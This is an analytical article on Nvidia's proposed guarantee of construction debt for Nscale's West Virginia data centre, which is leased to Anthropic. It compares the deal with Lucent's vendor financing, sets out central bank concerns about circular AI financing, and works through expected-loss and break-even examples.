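The guaranteed loan goes to builders, and none of it has to reach Nvidia. Nvidia gets paid later, when Nscale buys chips with money from lenders the guarantee doesn't protect. But Nscale won't buy chips without a data centre to put them in, so the guarantee still helps Nvidia make the sale. Parekh used the phrase "Bookings become buildings become billings" to describe the same sequence in Nvidia's support for OpenAI.

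Some of Nvidia's own cash could come straight back to it. It has committed $2 billion to Nscale's convertible notes. If Nscale spent all of that on chips for Anthropic, Nvidia would be supplying

$2 billion ÷ $16 billion = 12.5%

of the price itself. The real share should be lower, since Nscale has other data centres to fund. Other investors have put in money too. 杨 lists Aker, 8090 Industries and the Finnish network equipment maker Nokia alongside Nvidia in the March funding round.

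Nvidia's cash may also reach Nscale through Anthropic, in which Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion. If Anthropic took all of that money and spent it only on rent in West Virginia, it would cover about 16 months.

However, Anthropic has a large income from people and businesses that pay to use Claude. In February 2026 it put its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales converted to a yearly figure, at $14 billion, almost twice the yearly rent it would later promise Nscale. These customers are the project's most important source of outside money, because their payments eventually repay the lenders. If they keep paying, the project doesn't depend on Nvidia funding its own sales. But Anthropic has other bills, including contracts worth $95 billion with Fluidstack and SpaceX, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

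### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, new phone and internet companies were building networks with borrowed money, and Lucent lent some of them the money to buy its equipment. By September 2000 it had promised customers $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees on their other debts. Customers had used about $2 billion of the total.

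One of those customers was Winstar, which offered wireless internet connections to office buildings. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent more than $700 million. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment early, which made Lucent's sales look better. The court ordered Lucent to hand over about $188 million that Winstar had repaid.

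Many other new phone companies failed around the same time. Lucent lost $16.2 billion in its 2001 financial year, of which bad debts and customer loans accounted for a little over $2 billion. The collapse in sales did more lasting damage, with revenue from the businesses Lucent kept falling from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12.3 billion in 2002.

Nortel, its Canadian rival, had lent customers less, with roughly $1.4 billion outstanding, but lost $27.3 billion in 2001. Much of the loss came from writing down the value of companies it had bought during the boom. Nortel's revenue fell by almost two-thirds in two years.

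Bad loans were only a small part of what went wrong at either company. The loans also helped create sales that could not last, and both companies expanded as if they would. If the same happens to Nvidia, payments on its guarantees will probably be the smaller part of its losses.

Nvidia's guarantees are about as large as Lucent's loans and guarantees were, relative to sales, but much smaller relative to profit:

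| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees | $118 billion of guarantees |
| Share of a year's revenue | About 24% | About 25% |
| Time needed to earn that much profit | Between six and seven years | Less than six months |

The Nvidia column uses figures from the company's latest quarter, with that quarter's revenue multiplied by four to give yearly revenue. It leaves out Nvidia's promises to buy unsold computing power and its leases for other companies. Including them would raise the 25% to about 38%.

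The profit comparison strongly favours Nvidia. But Nvidia earned that profit during a boom, partly from the customers it supports. Lucent made a profit of about $1.2 billion in its 2000 financial year, and a year later it was losing more than that every month.

### Is circular financing illegal?

Gestión's *El riesgo oculto de Nvidia* (2026) begins with a worried chief executive asking this question at a business dinner in California. Helping customers pay is legal, and common in other industries. Carmakers lend to buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes help airlines borrow.

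Financing a customer's purchases becomes illegal when the seller misleads investors about it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, partly because staff had made undisclosed side agreements with buyers. Lucent paid a $25 million penalty. American accounting rules also let a company record a sale only if it will probably get paid. If the company gives a customer money without getting something of equal value back, it generally has to subtract that money from its revenue.

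Nvidia discloses the total of its guarantees, and Nscale's prospectus describes Nvidia's shareholding and notes. There is no sign of hidden agreements between the two companies, but investors can't see how much of Nvidia's revenue depended on its support. Nvidia's figure for sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies doesn't show this, because it includes sales to big businesses that needed no help.

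### What worries the central banks

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was worried that this financing ties companies and lenders together, making trouble at one more likely to spread to others.

The proposed deal in West Virginia fits that description rather well. Nvidia would be Nscale's shareholder, lender, chip supplier and guarantor, and also a shareholder in Nscale's tenant. The money would come through several kinds of debt, each with its own protections. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the guarantee would have a cap.

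Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double this year, to over $305 billion. That would be about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

The Federal Reserve raised a similar concern two weeks earlier. According to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Fed found that chip makers often guarantee the future value of chips that customers use as collateral, and often own shares in those customers. It called this circular financing and warned that these companies could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. The guarantee for Nscale would cover a building instead of chips, but the same warning applies.

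Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have a combined $3 trillion in AI commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. The figure includes leases and other contracts as well as guarantees, so most of it may be payment for things the companies use, such as rented data centres, rather than circular financing.

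Neither central bank predicted a crash. The Bank of England said that recent market swings had not spread far and that the British financial system had coped well. The Fed said the largest cloud companies had needed less debt for their data centres, at least until this year, because they had strong cash flows. Nscale doesn't have such cash flows, so it needs Nvidia to guarantee its debt.

### How good is the defence?

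Nvidia's defenders have a strong case that the demand is real, because Anthropic wants the computers even if Nvidia helps Nscale to borrow. Winstar and many similar companies built networks in the hope that customers would come, whereas Anthropic, which has billions of dollars of revenue, has already signed a contract with Nscale for the whole building.

They can also argue that a building is better collateral than equipment. Lucent's loans paid for telephone equipment that was worth little after the crash. A data centre shell should last for decades, and a new owner could fill it with any company's chips. Nvidia would lose the whole guaranteed amount only if the building were nearly worthless.

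This is a good argument if Nscale fails because of its own mistakes while other AI companies are doing well, since someone would then want the site, especially because electricity is scarce. It is much less convincing if demand for computing power has collapsed. When Global Crossing, which ran an international fibre-optic network, went bankrupt in January 2002, its cables still worked, but there were far too many of them. It listed assets of $22.4 billion, and an investor from Singapore later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million.

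Monarch could have a similar problem. It is remote, and its power plant is meant to supply the campus without the grid. If no AI company wanted the electricity, Nscale or Nvidia might have trouble selling it to anyone else.

### Why the losses would come together

Neoclouds are most likely to fail when demand for computing power is weak, which is also when Nvidia sells fewer chips. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is weakest when it has to pay.

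A fall in AI demand could hurt Nvidia in several ways at once:

- Neoclouds default, and lenders and landlords call on its guarantees.
- The data centres it has guaranteed become harder to sell, so each default costs more.
- Its shares in AI companies lose value.
- Customers order fewer chips, and some of them buy used chips from failed neoclouds instead.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI slump. Nscale has a 5% chance of defaulting in normal times and a 55% chance in a slump. Nvidia would pay $1.5 billion after a default in normal times, but $5 billion in a slump because the building would be hard to sell. Nscale's overall chance of default is

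90% × 5% + 10% × 55% = 10%,

and Nvidia's expected loss is

90% × 5% × $1.5 billion + 10% × 55% × $5 billion ≈ $340 million.

About 80% of the expected loss comes from the slump, even though a slump is unlikely. Multiplying the 10% chance of default by the normal payment of $1.5 billion gives only $150 million, which understates the expected loss.

Lost sales would probably cost Nvidia even more than the guarantees, as they did Lucent. Nvidia's October quarter had revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion a year. Suppose that sales fell by half, and that Nvidia would have kept 75% of the missing revenue as gross profit, which is what remains after the direct cost of making the chips. It would lose

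50% × $463 billion × 75% ≈ $174 billion

of gross profit in a year. That is more than the $118 billion it would owe if every guarantee cost the maximum.

Lenders relying on Nvidia's guarantee also have to consider its credit rating. On 25 November S&P put Nvidia's AA rating on watch for a downgrade, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). S&P cited the turmoil around Huang's resignation and return, not the guarantees. It expected to lower the rating by at most one step if nothing worse emerged, which would leave Nvidia comfortably investment grade. A long slump in AI demand could hurt the rating more, and debt that relied on Nvidia's guarantee could then be downgraded too.

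### Could the guarantee pay for itself?

Nvidia has a good reason to take these risks because it makes so much money on each chip. In an example based on rough assumptions, Nvidia sells $16 billion of chips for Anthropic's building and keeps 75%, or $12 billion, as gross profit. If Nscale instead defaults during construction, Nvidia sells no chips for the building and pays an average of $3 billion under the guarantee. The example also assumes, for now, that Nvidia could not have sold these chips to anyone else.

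| Chance that Nscale defaults | Expected gross profit | Expected loss on the guarantee | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.4 billion | $0.15 billion | $11.25 billion |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 20% | $9.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $9 billion |
| 40% | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| 80% | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing |

On these assumptions, the guarantee is worthwhile for Nvidia unless Nscale is more than 80% likely to default. An ordinary lender earns only interest, so it could not accept a risk anywhere near that high. One reason to worry about vendor financing is that a seller with very high profit margins can rationally support projects that a bank would be right to refuse.

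The example's assumptions favour Nvidia, though. Some of the $16 billion would go to other makers of server parts, and Nvidia could have to pay far more than $3 billion in a slump. Most importantly, the example assumes that every chip sale depends on the guarantee.

### Would Nvidia have sold the chips anyway?

If another customer would have bought the same chips, Nvidia takes on the guarantee for no extra profit. The next table shows how likely a default would have to be before the guarantee stopped being worthwhile. The last column assumes Nvidia has to pay the full $5.5 billion.

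| Share of chip sales that depend on the guarantee | Extra gross profit if Nscale succeeds | Break-even chance of default, $3 billion payment | Break-even chance of default, $5.5 billion payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12 billion | 80% | 69% |
| 25% | $3 billion | 50% | 35% |
| 5% | $0.6 billion | 17% | 10% |
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Nvidia's public statements suggest that the share is low. Huang says demand is enormous, and Kress says that if some customers defaulted, Nvidia could send its chips to others. At its latest rate, Nvidia sells $16 billion of products in less than two weeks. If it can easily find other buyers, both the accusation that it is creating false demand and the financial case for the guarantee look weak.

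Nvidia can answer that chips are no longer the main shortage, and that customers may not have enough powered buildings for the chips they want. If so, a chip that doesn't go to West Virginia can't simply go to another customer, and each new building leads to more sales. Nvidia's large supply commitments make the need for new buildings more urgent.

If the project failed, Nvidia might also lose some of Anthropic's business to Google and Amazon, though Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, whose largest data centres use Nvidia's chips.

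The share is probably well above 5% but well below 100%. Even at 25%, the guarantee would be a good bet for Nvidia at any plausible chance of default. It may also protect the $2 billion that Nvidia has committed to Nscale's notes. That is a less reassuring reason to sign, because a company that keeps supporting a customer to protect an earlier investment can lose both that investment and the new support.

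Nvidia's help seems to matter a lot to neoclouds as a group. 龙 writes that some of them will survive only if it continues. Those companies' orders are the part of Nvidia's sales that investors should trust least.

### Who would lose the money?

Who loses depends a lot on timing. If Nscale runs out of money during construction, most of the chips won't have been bought yet, and Nvidia's guarantee would cover much of the loss. If AI demand falls after the data centre opens, far more money will be at stake and the guarantee may no longer apply.

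| Who | Nscale defaults during construction | AI demand falls after the building opens |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale's shareholders | Could lose everything | Could lose everything if Anthropic stops paying |
| Holders of Nscale's notes | Could lose most of their money | Could lose most of their money |
| Construction lenders | Little, unless losses exceed any cap | Little if the guarantee still applies or the loan has been repaid |
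| Chip lenders | Little if they haven't paid out yet | Billions of dollars if Anthropic stops paying |
| Nvidia | The guarantee payment, its shares and notes, and the chip sale | Future chip sales, and possibly its shares, notes and a guarantee payment |
| Anthropic | Computing power it was counting on | Money, because it is committed to an old, higher price |

Nscale's shareholders are repaid last. 杨 names Nvidia, Aker, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust connected with Payne as owners of more than 5% each. One failed project would not automatically bankrupt the company, since project lenders normally can't claim the rest of its assets. But Nscale would lose a customer that provides 42% of its backlog, and could struggle to raise money for anything else.

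The noteholders would be repaid before the shareholders, but they have no collateral. They would have to rely on Nscale's other businesses for any repayment, such as Anyscale, a software company that Nscale agreed in July to buy for $1.65 billion. Nvidia is probably the largest noteholder, so it would lose money on the notes too.

Anthropic would not have to repay Nscale's debts. If the data centre was never finished, Anthropic would lose time and might have to pay more for computing power elsewhere. A fall in AI demand after the data centre opened could cost it more. Anthropic can leave if Nscale breaks the contract, but nobody has reported that it can leave because prices have fallen. If the market price of computing power dropped by 40%, Anthropic would be paying about $3 billion a year above the market rate. Nscale and its lenders would be unharmed as long as Anthropic could afford the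 payments.

The worst case for lenders is that Anthropic can't pay. If Nscale borrowed $13.8 billion against the chips, the amount it could get on the terms of its North Carolina loan, and repaid a sixth of it each year, it would owe $9.2 billion after two years. If Anthropic then stopped paying and the $16 billion of chips were worth 35% of their original price, the lenders could recover $5.6 billion by selling them and would lose the other $3.6 billion. Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips, and its guarantee on the building would not cover any of the lenders' loss.

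## What stands between the talks and a signed guarantee?

As of 4 December 2026, five weeks after the talks became public, no outlet had reported that Nvidia had signed a guarantee for Nscale or dropped the idea. The last report to cover Nvidia's side was The Information's mid-November article. According to its headline, deals with Nscale and Firmus depended on Nvidia continuing to invest.

The maximum amount of Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in the October quarter, International Business Times reported, enough to include a $5.5 billion guarantee for Nscale. The quarter ended on 25 October, four days before the first report of the talks described the deal as unsigned. The increase could still include Nscale's guarantee, because Nvidia's July-quarter figures included the Ohio guarantee, which it signed after that quarter ended. Nscale's amended prospectus of 12 November is better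 evidence that the guarantee was still unsigned, because Nscale would have had to describe a signed guarantee there, and Dina's account of the filing mentions none.

### Everyone would rather go last

Nscale needs commitments from several companies, and each has a good reason to wait for the others.

| Who has to commit | What they would want to see first |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | A realistic plan for the rest of the money |
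| Construction lenders | Nvidia's signature, and Nscale's own share of the cost |
| Investors in Nscale | Evidence that the data centre will get built |
| Chip lenders | A building on schedule, and a tenant that can't easily leave |
| Anthropic | Financing in place by its deadline |

Large construction projects bring their contracts into effect together, at what bankers call financial close. Each contract lists conditions that must be met first, and the lawyers arrange for them all to be met at the same time. The lenders would promise to lend if Nvidia guarantees the debt, Nvidia would promise to guarantee it if the lenders commit, and both promises would take effect at once. Home buyers who each need to sell one house to pay for the next do much the same by completing all the sales on the same day.

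Nvidia can sign before Nscale has the money, but all the parties need to agree on terms at about the same time, and a single party that hasn't agreed can delay the others.

Funding for the chips could come a little later than funding for construction, since the chips are installed after the building is finished, but it can't come much later. Without chips, the building earns nothing from Anthropic, so construction lenders and Nvidia will both want to know who will pay for the chips.

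### Eleven days without Huang

Nvidia's approval looked much less certain for part of November. Huang resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus. Venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals without him, according to Dina's summary of The Information's reporting. Colette Kress, the finance chief who had reportedly cut back the Ohio guarantee, became interim chief executive.

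Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Six days earlier, it had said on the earnings call that it did not intend to bring him back and had started looking for a successor (刘, 2026, *英伟达财报电话会*).

Huang's return probably makes the guarantee more likely, because he had pushed harder than anyone for Nvidia to support neoclouds. Others backed the policy too. 龙 reports that Huang's son-in-law, Nico Caprez, co-leads the Nvidia team that helps neoclouds find sites with power. Nobody has reported what Huang has decided about Nscale since he came back.

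Nvidia's latest figures are mixed evidence on whether it will sign. Its commitments to neoclouds, described in the previous quarter's filing as promises to buy unsold computing power, fell from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to 박지은 (2026), in *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Over the same three months, its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The larger supply commitments strengthen the case for helping Nscale, but also for helping whichever neocloud can open a data centre soonest.

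### Kress's conditions

Kress told analysts on the November call that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help with financing. She said Nvidia would examine each company and its business plan, 박지은 reported. Nscale's excellent tenant for the West Virginia building would help it in that review, but it is still making heavy losses, which would hurt it.

Under Kress's conditions for the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia also owes nothing if the project stalls before financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are all under way. Technopolis News wrote that Nvidia had not made this public before, and that Kress called it a clarification of existing terms, not a new policy. If so, Huang's return shouldn't change it.

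Nvidia hasn't said that the same conditions would apply to Nscale. If they did, Nscale would be only part of the way there:

| Condition in Ohio | Where Nscale stands in West Virginia |
|---|---|
| Financing | Still had at least $30 billion to raise in November |
| Land | Agreed in March to buy the company behind the site |
| Power | Has to build its own power plant, and still had questions about permits to resolve |
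| Computing equipment | Plans to use Vera Rubin chips, but lacks the money to buy them |

If the guarantee starts late, it could be useless to Nscale's construction lenders. A late start does little harm in Ohio, where the guarantee mainly matters after the buildings open.

Suppose lenders had paid out $1 billion for the shell by June 2027, but Nscale wasn't due to order its chips until September. If Nscale ran out of money in July, Nvidia would owe nothing under the Ohio conditions, because the chip purchase wouldn't yet be under way, and the lenders would be left with an unfinished building. Lenders would anticipate this risk, so they would either refuse to lend before September or charge as if there were no guarantee.

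The wording could solve this if "under way" meant a signed order with a small deposit, which Nscale could manage before construction went very far. But Nvidia sells the chips, so it would have some control over when the order counted as under way. Lenders wouldn't want Nvidia to be able to delay its own guarantee, so they would probably ask for a fixed test that didn't depend on its cooperation.

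Nvidia's conditions for its neocloud commitments are stricter still. According to 박지은, a neocloud must have a running data centre and the money for its equipment, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of the commitments. Requiring a running data centre suits a promise to buy unsold computing power, but it would defeat the purpose of a construction guarantee.

So the negotiators probably have to write a new kind of guarantee. If Nvidia accepts more construction risk, the guarantee becomes more useful to Nscale but moves further from the cautious terms Kress described. This may be one of the hardest points to agree on, although nobody outside the talks knows.

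### The IPO slips to 2027

Construction lenders will also expect Nscale to put in its own money, some of which it had hoped to raise from the IPO.

Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) described a possible delay in early November but could not verify it. On 3 December Bloomberg reported that Nscale now expected to list in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March. The date could still change, and the listing could come sooner, according to 东方财富网's summary.

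Nscale delayed its IPO partly because of the market, where shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply again in November, and partly because of its own record. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) also attributes the delay to construction problems in Britain and Norway. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* had raised a similar doubt before the delay. Investors are reluctant to pay a high price for data centres that don't exist yet, but Nscale needs their money to build them.

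How much the delay hurts depends on how much of the $30 billion lenders are willing to provide. The table below assumes that Nscale could spend all $3.36 billion from its pre-IPO round on the Anthropic data centre, and that the IPO would raise the full $3 billion Nscale hoped for.

| Lenders provide | Nscale must find | Shortfall before the IPO | Shortfall after the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | $10 billion | $6.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
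| 80% | $6 billion | $2.6 billion | Nothing |
| 90% | $3 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The IPO matters most in the middle row, where it would just about complete the funding. In the first row, which matches the two-to-one ratio Nscale was seeking in 2025, even a successful IPO would leave a large gap. Few lenders would accept the ratio in the last row for a company this young, unless Nvidia guaranteed much more than the shell.

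The real shortfalls are probably larger. Nscale has other data centres to pay for, and it lost about $670 million in the third quarter. Two more quarters like that would add about $1.3 billion of losses by the end of March. Some of those losses are depreciation, which doesn't use cash, but Nscale is also spending on construction that doesn't immediately show up as a loss.

The lower valuation is also a problem. At $30 billion, Nscale could raise $3 billion by selling 10% of the company. At $17.5 billion, the middle of the range that investors suggested, it would have to sell about 17%. If it sold only 10%, it would raise $1.75 billion, and the shortfall in the middle row would still be roughly $900 million.

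A signed guarantee before March would let Nscale show investors that the building had funding and that Nvidia would step in if construction payments stopped. Nscale might then get a better price for its shares, which would make it easier to cover its part of the cost. That gives it a strong reason to finish the talks before the IPO. Nvidia might prefer to sign afterwards, because a successful IPO would make it less likely that Nvidia would have to pay.

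### Could Nscale stay private?

Nscale's chief executive has said the company can stay private, but Nscale wrote in its November prospectus, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth".

Both statements can be true. A private company can borrow, or sell shares to a few large investors, and Nscale raised more than $5 billion that way in 2026, including the pre-IPO round. Prospectuses also tend to emphasize risks, because companies can be sued for leaving one out.

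Nscale's warning became more serious in November, when it said it would need more financing in 2027, 东方财富网 reported. It had previously said its existing resources would last at least 12 months. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete. That saves some money, but salaries are small compared with the cost of a $30 billion building, and Nscale still needs people to run its biggest construction project yet.

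Nscale can probably survive as a private company for a while, but paying for Anthropic's data centre will be much harder without its delayed IPO. Besides raising money from selling shares, an IPO would open up more ways to borrow, people familiar with Nscale's plans said, according to 东方财富网. Public companies reassure lenders because they publish regular accounts and can sell shares quickly.

Nvidia could fill some of the gap by buying more of Nscale's shares or notes. This would reassure the other lenders, but Nvidia would then be supplying part of the money that other investors were supposed to put in to show Nvidia they believed in the project.

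### Who pays for the chips?

Nscale doesn't need all the money for chips soon, because the first chips are not due to start running until late 2027. It could arrange a delayed draw loan, like the ones it signed in August for its sites in Texas and North Carolina, and take the money when the chips arrive. Lenders usually charge a fee for keeping money available. At 1% a year, a $13.8 billion loan would cost Nscale $138 million a year before it had borrowed anything. That is a lot relative to its revenue, but a signed loan would be worth the fee if it persuaded Nvidia and the construction lenders to commit.

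Chip lenders worry less than construction lenders about a half-built building, because they can refuse to pay out until it is ready. But they would want to be sure that Anthropic's contract would still be in force then.

### How long will Anthropic wait?

Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its financing deadline, but nobody has reported the date. If the deadline falls before March, Nscale can't rely on the IPO to meet it.

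The definition of financing matters as much as the date. If Anthropic only requires the construction money to be in place, Nvidia's guarantee might be enough. If Nscale has to show funding for the whole project, a guarantee on a $5.5 billion shell would cover less than a fifth of the amount needed.

Even with a generous deadline, Nscale has too little time to wait for the IPO before starting full-scale construction. An IPO at the end of March would leave about nine months of 2027 to finish enough of the building and its power supply for the first chips. The construction loan therefore almost has to come before the IPO, which makes Nvidia's guarantee more urgent than it was in October, when Nscale still hoped to list that year.

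Anthropic could help by extending the deadline. Lenders would want the extension in writing, because they couldn't risk billions of dollars on a tenant's goodwill. They would probably also ask Anthropic for a direct agreement, which lenders to large projects often sign with the main customer. It would require Anthropic to warn them before ending the contract and give them time to fix the problem.

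Nvidia would need the same right. If Anthropic could leave when Nvidia took over the site, Nvidia would be trying to sell an unfinished building in West Virginia with no tenant.
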